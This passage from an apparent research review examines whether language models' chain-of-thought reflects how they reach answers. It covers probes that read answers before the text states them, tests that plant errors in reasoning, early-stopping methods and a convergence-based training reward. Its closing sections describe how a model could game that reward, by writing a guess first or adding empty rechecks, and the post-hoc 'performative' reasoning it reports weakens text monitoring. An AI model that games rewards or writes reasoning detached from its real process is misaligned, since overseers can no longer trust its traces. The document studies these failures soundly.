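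A companion test put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as with truncation, and all eight scored higher. Models may therefore follow a mistake in text they didn't need. Some of the increase could also be noise, since resampling the rest of a chain can change the answer even without a mistake.

Lanham and colleagues treated early answering as an incomplete test of faithfulness. They write that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a model might recall an answer at once and then correctly write down the facts that support it. They also write that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

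### When the text lags behind the answer

*Reasoning Theater* examines how long a model's text takes to reveal an answer that other methods can already detect. It tests DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, comparing forced answers, the text monitor described earlier, and an activation probe that predicts which of four options the model will finally choose.

On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of the MMLU academic questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and generally improved together. To quantify this, the paper computes how fast each readout's accuracy rises over the trace and takes the difference between the rates.

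| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Difficulty affects DeepSeek-R1's rate much more than GPT-OSS-120B's, which falls by only about half on the harder benchmark. The measure compares only how fast the probe and the monitor improve, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. A score of 0.012 therefore means that the two improved at nearly the same speed, but the probe may still have detected information that the text didn't reveal.

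Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces illustrate the difference. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% from the beginning and stayed there. In a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% for an answer based on Python 2. At step 38 the model considered how the versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. The model can therefore genuinely change its answer even after the probe reaches 90% confidence.

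Moments of apparent doubt were rarer when the probe was confident throughout. In the 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, the monitor found 2.0 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. *Reasoning Theater* concludes that these moments reflect genuine uncertainty. However, easy questions would produce both a confident probe and few second thoughts, so the comparison can't show that a particular "wait" accompanied a change of belief. The researchers found no consistent pattern when they checked the timing within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe, whereas in GPT-OSS-120B the text tended to change before the probe did.

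Among DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models distilled from it, larger models' answers were also generally easier to decode at the start of MMLU traces. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, decoding accuracy at that point was near chance. Larger models probably store more of the relevant facts, so the same questions are easier for them.

Most derivations state their answer at the end, so a monitor that waits for a stated answer will detect it later than the probe does, even when the model uses every step. This lag is a difference in timing and doesn't establish whether the written steps produced the answer.

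In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a lag between when a model commits to an answer and when the answer appears in its text. They tested nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they checked whether the probability of the correct answer's token, read from the model's hidden states, exceeded 0.3, and whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% were "confabulated" steps, where the probability barely changed. They interpret these steps as text the model writes after it has committed to an answer.

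That reading is too strong for some of the steps. The definition requires a mismatch and a flat probability, but the probability doesn't have to be high, so a step can qualify even if the probability stays low after the answer has appeared in the text. Li and colleagues also estimate that 85.4% of confabulated steps come from traces in which the model had not committed to an answer at least two steps before the text reached it.

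They also warn that the signal can place commitment too late, because it may follow the model's readiness to write the answer token rather than whether it has already worked out the solution. In one MATH-500 trace, Qwen2.5-14B applied an inequality at step 2 that showed a product was at least 16, but the probability of the answer was still 0.00. It rose to 1.00 only at step 3, where the model wrote that the minimum value was therefore 16.

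Another of their traces resembles the pens example. Llama 3.1 8B kept at least 0.89 on the correct option, B (1.58 m/s), for 15 steps of a physics question, even though its written calculation gave 0.5 m/s. It then wrote that its result matched none of the options.

### Answers available before the first step

Some answers can be predicted from a model's activations before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes on the last token before the reasoning in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, the probes predicted the final yes or no with an AUROC of at least 0.988. On logical deduction, their AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also generally improved accuracy more on that task, raising Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%. The models therefore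 probably worked out many of those answers as they wrote.

Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the model's activations to push it towards the opposite answer. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. The steered models sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and sometimes stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. An internal answer can therefore shape the written steps. But the researchers pushed at every token after the prompt, including the answer itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the internal answer present before the reasoning began.

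Tests that altered the reasoning text show that an answer available early isn't necessarily final. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning for the opposite answer changed more than half of the answers on the anachronism task in every model. The models therefore followed wrong reasoning even on a task where they had little need of reasoning.

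*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measured how strongly Mistral-7B favoured an option on common-sense questions before reasoning. When the preference was stronger, the reasoning tended to be shorter, with more explanation of the favoured answer and less argument against the alternatives. The model was also more likely to keep its first answer, including when it was confidently wrong. These are correlations, and the difference in reasoning could also arise because questions with obvious answers need less argument.

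*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports a case where reasoning changed little. A 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answered each question about news events ten times with reasoning and ten times without. The forced and reasoned answers matched on 67% of the main test questions, as mentioned earlier, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same either way, and reasoning raised accuracy on the main test by only 1.9 percentage points. Since the most common answer changed on about a third of the main test questions, most of these changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled each other out.

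This is good evidence that the reasoning added little accuracy on these questions. It is weaker evidence about cause, because a model may use its written reasoning to reach an answer it could also have reached without it. The study tested more directly whether the written reasoning reflects what changed a forecast. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompts of an 8-billion-parameter version. In 460 cases, the removal shifted the stated probability by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. When they inserted a misleading article instead, the model usually cited it. It failed to mention the article in only 2.9% of the questions where the article swayed it. A consistency score can't detect either kind of influence, because every prefix includes the articles as part of the question.

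### Damaging the steps

A more direct way to study whether the written steps cause the answer is to alter the text and see whether the answer changes. Scalena and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. They picked a share of the numbers at random and shifted each by between 1 and 5, up or down. In the "before" condition, they kept only the text up to the jump in confidence and altered numbers in it. In the "after" condition, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the jump. They then forced the model to answer and checked whether its answer still matched the original.

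| Numbers changed | Answer survives, damage before the jump | Answer survives, damage after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues take this as evidence that the steps after the jump have little to no effect on the answer. But when the damage comes after the jump, the model can still read the intact derivation, whereas it has only the damaged text when the damage comes before. Damage before the jump should therefore do more harm even if both parts of the trace were equally useful.

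Copying may add to the difference, because the sentence at the jump often states the result. If the answer appeared once in the kept text and the model copied it, changing 20% of the numbers would alter the answer in about 20% of runs. This would explain about half of the 39% of answers lost, and 50 of the 73 points lost at 50% damage. The table does not show whether the changed numbers broke the derivation or only a copy of the answer.

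The result shows that the model uses the text before the jump, at least on these problems. The filter had already removed the problems it could solve without reasoning. The text after the jump also affects the answer, since damaging half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers. A fairer comparison would add two conditions, one that damages the text before the jump and leaves the rest of the trace intact, and one that keeps only the text after the jump. Scalena and colleagues caution against calling that later text useless. It might calibrate the model's confidence or support later turns of a conversation, and forcing an answer wouldn't detect either effect.

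Forcing the answer also gives the model no chance to notice damage to its written steps. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. For Gemma 2 9B, the planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% and 57.9%. The model seems to rely on its written steps mainly for questions it can't easily answer without them.

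The type of error differed between these benchmarks, so Jia and Mu also compared numerical errors alone. These led to wrong answers 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on a multi-step arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. They attribute nearly all of the explained variation to the task and less than 1% to the type of error. But the type of error can matter within a task. On the arithmetic task, errors in words, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer, led to wrong answers at most 24.2% of the time.

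When the model recovered, it either corrected the error explicitly or carried on as if it weren't there. Jia and Mu used another model to tell these apart, but the share of recoveries it classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its prompt. The count of wrong answers is the reliable result, since two human annotators agreed on whether the answer was wrong in all 500 cases they labelled.

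A model that recovers from an error inserted into a step may still have used that step in the original run. Suppose a researcher changes 60 to 70 in the corrected pens trace, and the model recalculates 60 from the question and still answers 45. The model can reach 45 without the written 60, but it may have used the written 60 when the trace was unedited. Tests of this kind can therefore show that the model doesn't depend on a step, but they can miss a step that it used.

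*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates the causal contribution of each reasoning step and finds that only a small subset influences the model's prediction. These steps are often interleaved with decorative ones, so the reasoning often can't be split at a convergence point into text that affects the answer and text that doesn't. The paper describes its method as approximate and says it may miss some causal routes.

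### A check can matter without changing the answer

Much of the text after convergence is checking. A check can matter even when it leaves the answer unchanged, because the answer would have changed if the check had failed.

Suppose a model's first answer is correct in 950 of 1,000 traces. The model then checks each answer, correcting 80% of the errors and never changing a correct answer to a wrong one. The check therefore corrects 40 traces and raises accuracy from 95% to 99%. In the other 960, the answer stays the same. A researcher who looked only at those 960 traces would see checks that never changed the answer, although the same procedure corrected most of the errors in the full set.

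Li and colleagues try to answer this objection by examining 1,704 confabulated steps in 314 traces. The committed answer never changed during any of these steps, and they argue that if the steps were real checks, at least a few would have led to a revision. But a step counts as confabulated only if the probability of the answer barely changes. A check that led to a revision would usually change that probability by more, so the definition nearly guarantees the result by excluding such checks.

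They have better evidence from replacing the text of such steps, which lowered accuracy by only 0.002, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. The answers evidently didn't depend on the wording of those steps. But when a trace's answer is already right, deleting a working check would also leave accuracy unchanged.

*First Try Matters* (2025) compares the first answer stated in a trace with the final one. Averaged over eight models, the text after the first answer took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 percentage points. In most cases, less than 2% of the reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. A low share is partly to be expected if most first answers were already correct, so it is more useful to measure how many of the wrong answers were repaired. If 20% of first answers were wrong and checking added 2.5 points, it would have repaired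 a net eighth of the errors, a modest improvement.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checking after the answer corrected only five failed answers, and all five corrections concerned formatting. This is stronger evidence of idle checking, because there were real errors to find.

Checks inside the derivation seem to have more effect. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84% where the model explicitly corrected an earlier step. That figure excludes checks that made no correction, so it doesn't measure how often checking succeeds overall. Many of these corrections probably happen before the final answer settles, so a convergence score would count them as instability.

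Planting errors in the reasoning can show whether a check that reports no problems is able to detect one. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning and tests whether the model recovers. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) disturbs a model's own reasoning at fixed points and finds that short expressions of doubt, such as "wait", are central to recovery. Recovering from some disturbances can also lengthen the reasoning by up to 250%.

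To test whether the text after convergence affects the final answer, a researcher could plant a wrong answer at the convergence point, then force an immediate answer from some copies of the trace and let the others continue. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* came close to this design with its false corrections. The model usually repeated the planted answer when forced to answer immediately, but nearly always recovered when allowed to continue. Without the planted error, continuing would have seemed to add almost nothing.

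## Stopping early and training on convergence

A model that stops once its answer has settled saves tokens, but it also skips any check that would have caught a mistake. A stopping rule has to work while the model is still reasoning, when nobody knows whether the answer will change again.

### Stopping after k equal answers

The simplest rule forces an answer after every step and stops once k answers in a row agree. The trajectory used earlier to define the scores is 12, 12, 18, 12, 12, 18, 18, 24, 18, 18, 18. With k = 2, the rule stops after the first step and returns 12, although the trace ends on 18 and converges only at step 8. With k = 3, the first run of three equal answers is the last three readings, so the rule returns 18 but doesn't save any steps.

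The rule also fails on a less erratic trace. The trace that gives 12 at its first five readings and 18 at the other six changes its answer only once, but the rule stops on 12 for any k up to 5 and runs to the end with k = 6. No value of k stops the trace at step 5, its convergence point, because the rule can't use later readings.

Liu and Wang tested the rule by taking a reading after every sentence. The table shows their results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with the reduction in tokens in brackets. The last column shows results for a stopper they trained on the model's activations.

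| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Stop after k equal answers | Learned stopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% (36.7%) | 38.0% (47.7%) |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% (18.3%) | 86.8% (33.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% (74.7%) | 90.0% (17.2%) |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 14.1% (76.5%) | 30.3% (18.1%) |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% (82.0%) | – |

The rule works on factual questions, where the answer usually settles at once and further reasoning sometimes makes it wrong. On MATH-500, it lowered all five models' accuracy by 23 to 39 percentage points, while the learned stopper lowered it by 1 to 5. Nearly all the MATH-500 accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 problems, so the drop from 91.0% to 90.0% may reflect a single problem.

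Prompting the same model with a token budget cut its token use on MATH-500 by 33.7%, about twice the learned stopper's saving, with 88.0% accuracy. On R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the prompt also saved more tokens than the stopper, and accuracy was higher (87.0% against 86.0%).

### The first agreement usually comes too early

Mo and colleagues measured how accurate the answer is when a rule of this kind is first satisfied. They took 1,500 MATH-500 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, read an answer every 64 tokens, and looked for the first three readings in a row that agreed and contained no word such as "wait" or "but". In the 1,477 traces where this happened, the agreed answer was correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the same traces run to the end.

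In nearly half of the traces (736), the readings agreed at some point on an answer that later changed, and 84.2% of those traces still ended correctly. Agreement at the end of a trace was a much better sign that the answer was right. When the last five readings agreed, their answer was correct 90.4% of the time, but the trace is already finished by then, so stopping saves no computation.

A wider test covered two models, three mathematics benchmarks and 684 traces, without the filter on hesitant words. Half of the first agreements came within the first tenth of the trace, and only 27.5% of the agreed answers were correct. In the few traces where the first agreement came between 40% and 60% of the way through, 77% of the agreed answers were correct.

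The obvious remedy is to require a longer run. Mo and colleagues tried this on 3,420 traces, taking a reading every 128 tokens and not allowing a stop before token 512.

| Equal readings required | Stops on an answer the trace later abandons | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 59.7% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

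The saving shrinks because a long run takes many tokens to collect. At this spacing, twelve readings cover 1,408 tokens and thirty cover 3,712, so a model that settles early has to write that many more tokens before the rule stops it.

At twelve readings, the rule stopped 2,045 traces, 216 of them on an answer that later changed in the full trace. In 155 of the 216, the rule returned a wrong answer and the full trace ended on the correct one. In 45, both answers were wrong, and in 16 the rule returned the correct answer and the full trace ended on a wrong one. Stopping early lost a net 139 correct answers, or 6.8% of the stopped traces.

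The ratio of 155 to 16 overstates how much more the later reasoning helps than harms. As Mo and colleagues point out, 93.3% of these traces ended correctly, so stopping early could lose far more correct answers than it could gain. They also left out traces that hit the token limit. Counting those as wrong raises the number of rescued answers from 16 to 57 but leaves the 155 lost corrections unchanged.

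### No agreement rule passed, but a confidence rule did

Mo and colleagues varied the length of the run, the share of readings that must agree, the spacing of the readings, the earliest permitted stop and two filters on the answers, which gave 3,520 stopping rules. Before looking at the held-out results, they fixed three gates, each of which limited the accuracy a rule could lose and required a minimum saving. A rule also had to save tokens in most of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed.

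The table compares the agreement rules with DEER, an early-stopping method by Yang and colleagues. When the reasoning changes direction, DEER has the model write a trial answer and stops the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer exceeds a threshold.

| Gate | Accuracy loss allowed | Saving required | Smallest loss of any agreement rule at that saving | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 points | 10% | 2.7 points | Loses 0.3, saves 28.2% |
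| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 6.2 points | Loses 1.0, saves 29.6% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 11.8 points | Loses 2.8, saves 31.9% |

None of the 3,520 rules passed any gate. Only 40 kept the loss within one point, and the best of those saved 0.2% of tokens. On the training problems, however, 478 rules had passed a gate, so selecting and evaluating a rule on the same problems could easily have produced an apparent success.

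How far the agreement rules fell short depends on how the results are averaged. Mo and colleagues gave every combination of model, benchmark and seed the same weight, so six AIME problems counted as much as 100 from MATH-500. With every problem weighted equally, 634 rules stayed within one point and the best saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%. By that measure, agreement is a weak but somewhat useful stopping signal, though it saves only about a third as much as DEER.

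DEER differs from the agreement rules in where it checks the reasoning and in using confidence instead of agreement as the signal. Mo and colleagues tested these changes separately and together. With at most one point of accuracy lost, checking agreement at DEER's positions saved 3.9%, checking confidence at the original positions saved 13.9%, and making both changes saved 28.3%. At a given saving, switching to confidence usually reduced the accuracy loss, but switching positions didn't.

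Confidence probably helps because a forced answer can stay the same while its probability changes a lot. A placeholder such as 0 might repeat for many readings at a low probability, which an agreement rule doesn't measure. Checking confidence wouldn't protect against confident wrong answers.

DEER's success also depends on the version and the model. The version that passed the gates has the model submit its trial answer. In a reproduction of plain DEER on the same traces, accuracy rose by 0.8 points for Qwen3-8B but fell by 4.8 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. CertaIndex, the agreement rule that supplied the wording of the second query above, lowered accuracy by 70.1 and 55.9 points on these two models at its default setting.

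All these savings count only generated tokens. Each reading also requires the model to process the question and the prefix, which takes almost no extra computation if the server has stored its earlier work but a lot otherwise. Mo and colleagues put this extra input at 11 to 53 times the tokens of the full trace for the fixed reading schedules and about four times for DEER. They cite a study by Dong and colleagues in which a stopping policy saved 32% of tokens with stored computation but used 121% more without it. Someone who forces answers through a provider's ordinary interface could therefore pay more by stopping early.

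### Learning when to stop

Training traces are complete, so a learned stopper can be trained on the convergence point in each one. Liu and Wang label each sentence before that point 0 and the rest 1. They feed the model's final-layer activations, sentence by sentence, into an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from earlier steps. The LSTM estimates the probability that each sentence's label is 1, and the reasoning stops when that probability passes a threshold chosen on separate problems.

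The activation probes described earlier, from Datta and colleagues and from Scalena and colleagues, can also trigger early stopping when they classify the current answer as final. Scalena and colleagues' probe also distinguishes final answers from confident intermediate ones, which agreement rules fail to do.

A probe that scores well on individual sentences can still be a poor stopping rule, because one false alarm ends the trace. If a probe had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each of the 100 sentences before the convergence point, it would stop 63% of traces too early. Real errors on neighbouring sentences are correlated, so the actual figure would probably be lower. A probe still needs to be tested on the answers users would receive, with its threshold fixed in advance.

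Brown and colleagues' method, Settle, trains the language model itself to decide when to stop, using the existing token that closes the thinking block. They read forced answers at up to 40 points in each finished trace and label a point y = 1 ("stop") only if its answer and all later ones match the final reading. They use the final reading only for comparison. In the main trajectory above, A8 and A9 would be labelled "stop". A2, A5 and A6 also give 18 but would be labelled "continue", because the answer changes again after them.

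If p is the probability of the closing token at a labelled point, the training loss is

−Σ [w × y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)] + λ × Σ KL.

The first sum raises p where the answer is stable and lowers it elsewhere, and a larger w makes the model stop sooner. The second sum covers all other positions in the trace, where KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the penalty for this. Without this penalty, the trained model repeated the closing token or gave no final answer, and its accuracy fell to 0.03%.

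For Qwen3-4B, 1,000 traces from 50 problems were enough, and a training run took about 56 minutes on one GPU. On MATH-500, the average output fell 39.9%, from 4,829 to 2,904 tokens. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%, and the 95% interval for the change was −1.3 to +0.3 points. These accuracies include forced answers for traces that reached the token limit.

To test whether the labels or the shorter traces accounted for Settle's results, Brown and colleagues also trained the model to imitate the same traces, each cut at its first stable answer. At almost the same length (2,345 tokens for imitation and 2,355 for Settle with a larger w), imitation reached 87.5% and Settle reached 93.6%. Imitation also teaches the model the exact wording of each trace, even when the trace is wrong, while Settle mostly leaves the wording unchanged.

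After training, the probability of the closing token reflects more than the length of the reasoning so far. Among points with the same token count where the current answer was already correct, this probability predicted whether the answer would stay correct with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.50, or chance, for the original model. An AUROC of 0.70 is moderate, so stopping based on this probability could still be premature in many cases.

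In the same comparison, an LSTM stopper of Liu and Wang's design reached 90.5% with 4,038 tokens, clearly worse than Settle on both counts. DEER came much closer, reaching 94.8% with 3,153 tokens, while Settle reached 94.4% with 2,904. Both percentages count only answers the model reached without being forced at the limit. However, DEER's trial answers take extra time. On 100 problems processed 32 at a time, DEER took 521 seconds, compared with 302 for Settle and 324 for the original model. On a busy server, Settle's 40% saving in tokens can therefore shrink to a 7% saving in time.

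With the same stopping weight, Settle's results varied across other tests. It used 13.2% fewer tokens on GPQA-Diamond with almost no change in accuracy. On Minerva, another mathematics set, it used 49.1% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points. On OlympiadBench, accuracy rose by 3.8 points.

The labels don't depend on whether the answer is correct, so training on them also teaches the model to stop when its reasoning stays on a wrong answer. Brown and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the remaining text didn't correct the answer anyway. That is true of the recorded trace, but a different continuation from the same point might have corrected it, and one trace per label isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

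### An audit of ten stopping methods

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on five open-weight models and eight benchmarks. The researchers recorded each model's full traces and used each method to pick a stopping point in those same traces, so differences in accuracy couldn't come from differences in the reasoning before the stop. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Answer Convergence is their version of Liu and Wang's agreement rule, and DynaSor is the system that uses CertaIndex.

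| Model | Full reasoning | Answer Convergence | DynaSor | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.4% | 57.7% | 53.4% | 57.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% | 74.1% | 70.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 65.6% | 51.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 72.1% | 59.9% | 74.0% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 72.1% | 62.8% | 72.7% |

DEER beat both agreement methods on four of the five models, but it scored 3 to 12 points below full reasoning, a much larger gap than in Mo and colleagues' test. Mo and colleagues tried 14 thresholds for DEER and used the stronger version, which may explain much of the difference. The audit also used newer models and a wider range of questions. A threshold that is safe for one model seems to need checking before it is used on another.

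Only one method, which monitors statistical signs of uncertainty, kept its loss against full reasoning to 1.4 points or less on all five models, and it saved few tokens. Nguyen and colleagues left agreement methods out of the main comparison on coding problems because each trial answer would be a whole program. Confidence is also harder to judge on these problems, since the first 20 tokens of a program are often just imports and a function header. On two factuality benchmarks, Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.5% with DEER, below the 52.4% it scored with no reasoning.

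The audit estimates the room for improvement with an oracle that tries 12 token budgets and picks the smallest one that gives a correct answer. For gpt-oss-20b, this raised accuracy from 82.4% to 89.4% on the benchmarks in the table. Because the oracle uses the answer key, it also counts lucky guesses as gains. A model that guessed independently at each budget on a yes-or-no question would be right at least once in 12 attempts 99.98% of the time. Answers at neighbouring budgets are far from independent, so the inflation is smaller, but no actual stopping rule could achieve the full 7-point gain.

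The paper's efficiency score, TITE, sets 1,000 accuracy targets between the accuracy without reasoning and the oracle's accuracy. At each target, it divides the number of tokens the oracle uses by the number the method uses, then averages the ratios. A value of 1 would match the oracle everywhere, and the highest value in the study was 0.468. TITE needs similar care because a method can score well by answering easy questions with few tokens while failing hard ones. For Gemma 4 on the benchmarks in the table, a vote among the stopping methods had the highest TITE but cut accuracy from 60.4% to 45.8%.

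Later reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. After one method had stopped on a correct answer, up to 20.6% of the answers from later stopping points were wrong, with the highest rate for R1-Qwen3-8B on a yes-or-no factuality test. Much of this could be random variation, so Nguyen and colleagues sampled eight answers at each of many random stopping points and estimated the drops that sampling noise alone would produce. The observed drops exceeded that estimate by 1.2 points on average. Later reasoning therefore does some harm, but in most settings it seems to reduce accuracy less than stopping too early, which was the main cause of failure for most methods.

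Closing the thinking block early didn't always end the reasoning, which sometimes continued in the answer the user sees. After very early stops, nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers contained signs of continued reasoning, whereas gpt-oss-20b's contained almost none. Nguyen and colleagues detected these signs mainly through words such as "wait" and "actually", so the rates are approximate.

They also had another language model rate how well the remaining text supported the answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. Even among correct answers, four stopping methods scored below full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons. DEER lost between 4 and 27 points. Stopping early can therefore leave accuracy unchanged but remove steps a reader would need to check the answer.

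### Rewarding convergence in training

CoVo, a training method by Zhang and colleagues, uses convergence to reward a model's reasoning traces. In reinforcement learning, a model samples several traces for a question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more probable. The reward normally comes from an answer key, but CoVo calculates it from consistency and volatility, assuming that correct traces have higher consistency and lower volatility. On MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues measured an average volatility of 0.27 for correct traces and 0.82 for incorrect ones. These averages pool all questions, so part of the gap may come from differences in question difficulty.

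The method samples 16 traces per question and groups them by final answer. All traces in a group receive the same reward. The simpler of its two formulas is the group's average of consistency minus volatility:

linear reward = (1/G) × Σ (Cᵢ − Vᵢ),

where G is the number of traces in the group. Suppose two traces end on 18, one with consistency 0.5 and volatility 0.7, like the main trajectory, and the other with 0.8 and 0.1. Their scores are −0.2 and 0.7, so the group's reward is 0.25.

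Zhang and colleagues prefer a second formula, which they say is less sensitive to outliers. It turns each trace into an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. The reward is the length of the arrows' sum divided by G:

vector reward = (1/G) × √( (Σ Cᵢ cos Vᵢ)² + (Σ Cᵢ sin Vᵢ)² ).

For two traces this simplifies to

½ × √( C₁² + C₂² + 2C₁C₂ cos(V₁ − V₂) ).

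The vector reward depends only on the difference between the two volatilities, not on their size. For the two traces above, it is 0.62. If the second trace's volatility rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the arrows line up and the vector reward rises to 0.65, even though that trace now settles much later. The same change lowers the linear reward from 0.25 to −0.05. Changing every volatility in a group by the same amount leaves the vector reward unchanged, and in a group with a single trace, volatility has no effect on it.

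This contradicts the paper's claim that higher volatility always lowers the vector reward. When trace i's volatility rises by Δ, the appendix derives a change in the reward that depends on the sine of

Vᵢ − Vⱼ + Δ/2

for each other trace j. If all these terms are positive, the reward falls. The appendix justifies that sign by supposing that the change moves the trace away from its group. In the example, the trace moves towards the other one. The term is 0.1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.3, so the reward rises. The proof holds for a trace that becomes later than its group but not for one that started out earlier and falls back to join it.

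The effect is limited because volatility barely changes this reward. All the angles lie between 0 and 1 radian, so every arrow is within 0.5 radians of the middle direction. The cosine of 0.5 is 0.88, so the reward is always between 88% and 100% of the group's average consistency. The vector form therefore rewards consistency, with a small deduction when the traces in a group settle at different times. Training may still reduce volatility indirectly, since traces that settle earlier usually have higher consistency.

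The total reward adds a "curiosity" bonus for steps the model gave a low probability, with a penalty to stop a few very improbable tokens from dominating. The bonus is meant to keep the traces varied, since the method has nothing to compare when they all end on the same answer.

The next table shows accuracy on MATH-500. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, uses an answer key here, and TTRL rewards the most common answer among the samples.

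| Model | Before training | GRPO, with answer key | TTRL, majority answer | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 47.0% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6% | 67.4% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% |

CoVo did about as well as training with an answer key, a good result for a method that uses no labels. But so did TTRL, which doesn't use the intermediate states. CoVo's lead over TTRL is one or two problems out of 500, too small to show that the convergence scores added anything to a majority vote.

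The two forms of the reward also performed similarly. With the curiosity bonus, the vector form beat the linear one by 0.2 points on Llama3.2-3B and 0.4 on Qwen2.5-3B. Volatility has little effect on the vector form, so rewarding average consistency alone might work just as well. A run with only that reward would test this.

### Raising the reward without reasoning better

Zhang and colleagues criticise majority voting because a model could earn its reward by answering 0 to every question. CoVo's convergence reward has the same weakness. Suppose 14 of the model's 16 traces end on 0, and 0 is the nearest answer at every state of those 14. Those traces have a consistency of 1 and a volatility of 0, so both formulas give them the maximum reward of 1. If the other two reach the correct answer, 46, but settle on it late, they might have a consistency of 0.3 and receive about 0.3 from the vector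 form. Training would push the model further towards 0, unless the curiosity bonus outweighed the difference.

Less extreme changes would also raise the reward. A model could write a guess in its first line, and every later state would then tend to favour that guess, whether or not it was right. It could also add rechecks once it had an answer. Adding 30 rechecks to the late-answer trace described earlier would raise its linear reward from −0.5 to 0.62 without changing the answer.

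Some evidence suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale in CoVo's experiments. Accuracy rose on benchmarks with answer keys, and the reward identified correct answers more steadily during training than a majority vote did. The traces also stayed more varied than with GRPO. On MATH, their entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 0.150 before training to 0.082 with CoVo and to 0.033 with GRPO.

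CoVo's developers reported all of these results, after a single pass through the training data with models of at most 7 billion parameters. Their proof that CoVo improves true accuracy doesn't address the danger, because it assumes that the reward ranks a correct answer highest and rarely scores wrong answers incorrectly.

*Drop the Act* trains in nearly the opposite direction, against the text a model writes after its answer is recoverable. It counts the answer as recoverable from the first prefix whose forced answer is correct. The table shows how some changes to a trace would affect the two objectives.

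| Change to the trace | CoVo's convergence reward | Objective that penalises text after the answer is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Adding rechecks after the answer | Usually rises | Gets worse |
| Writing a correct guess first, then the derivation | Usually rises | Gets worse, since the derivation now counts as unnecessary |
| Holding back the decisive calculation until the end | Usually falls | Improves |
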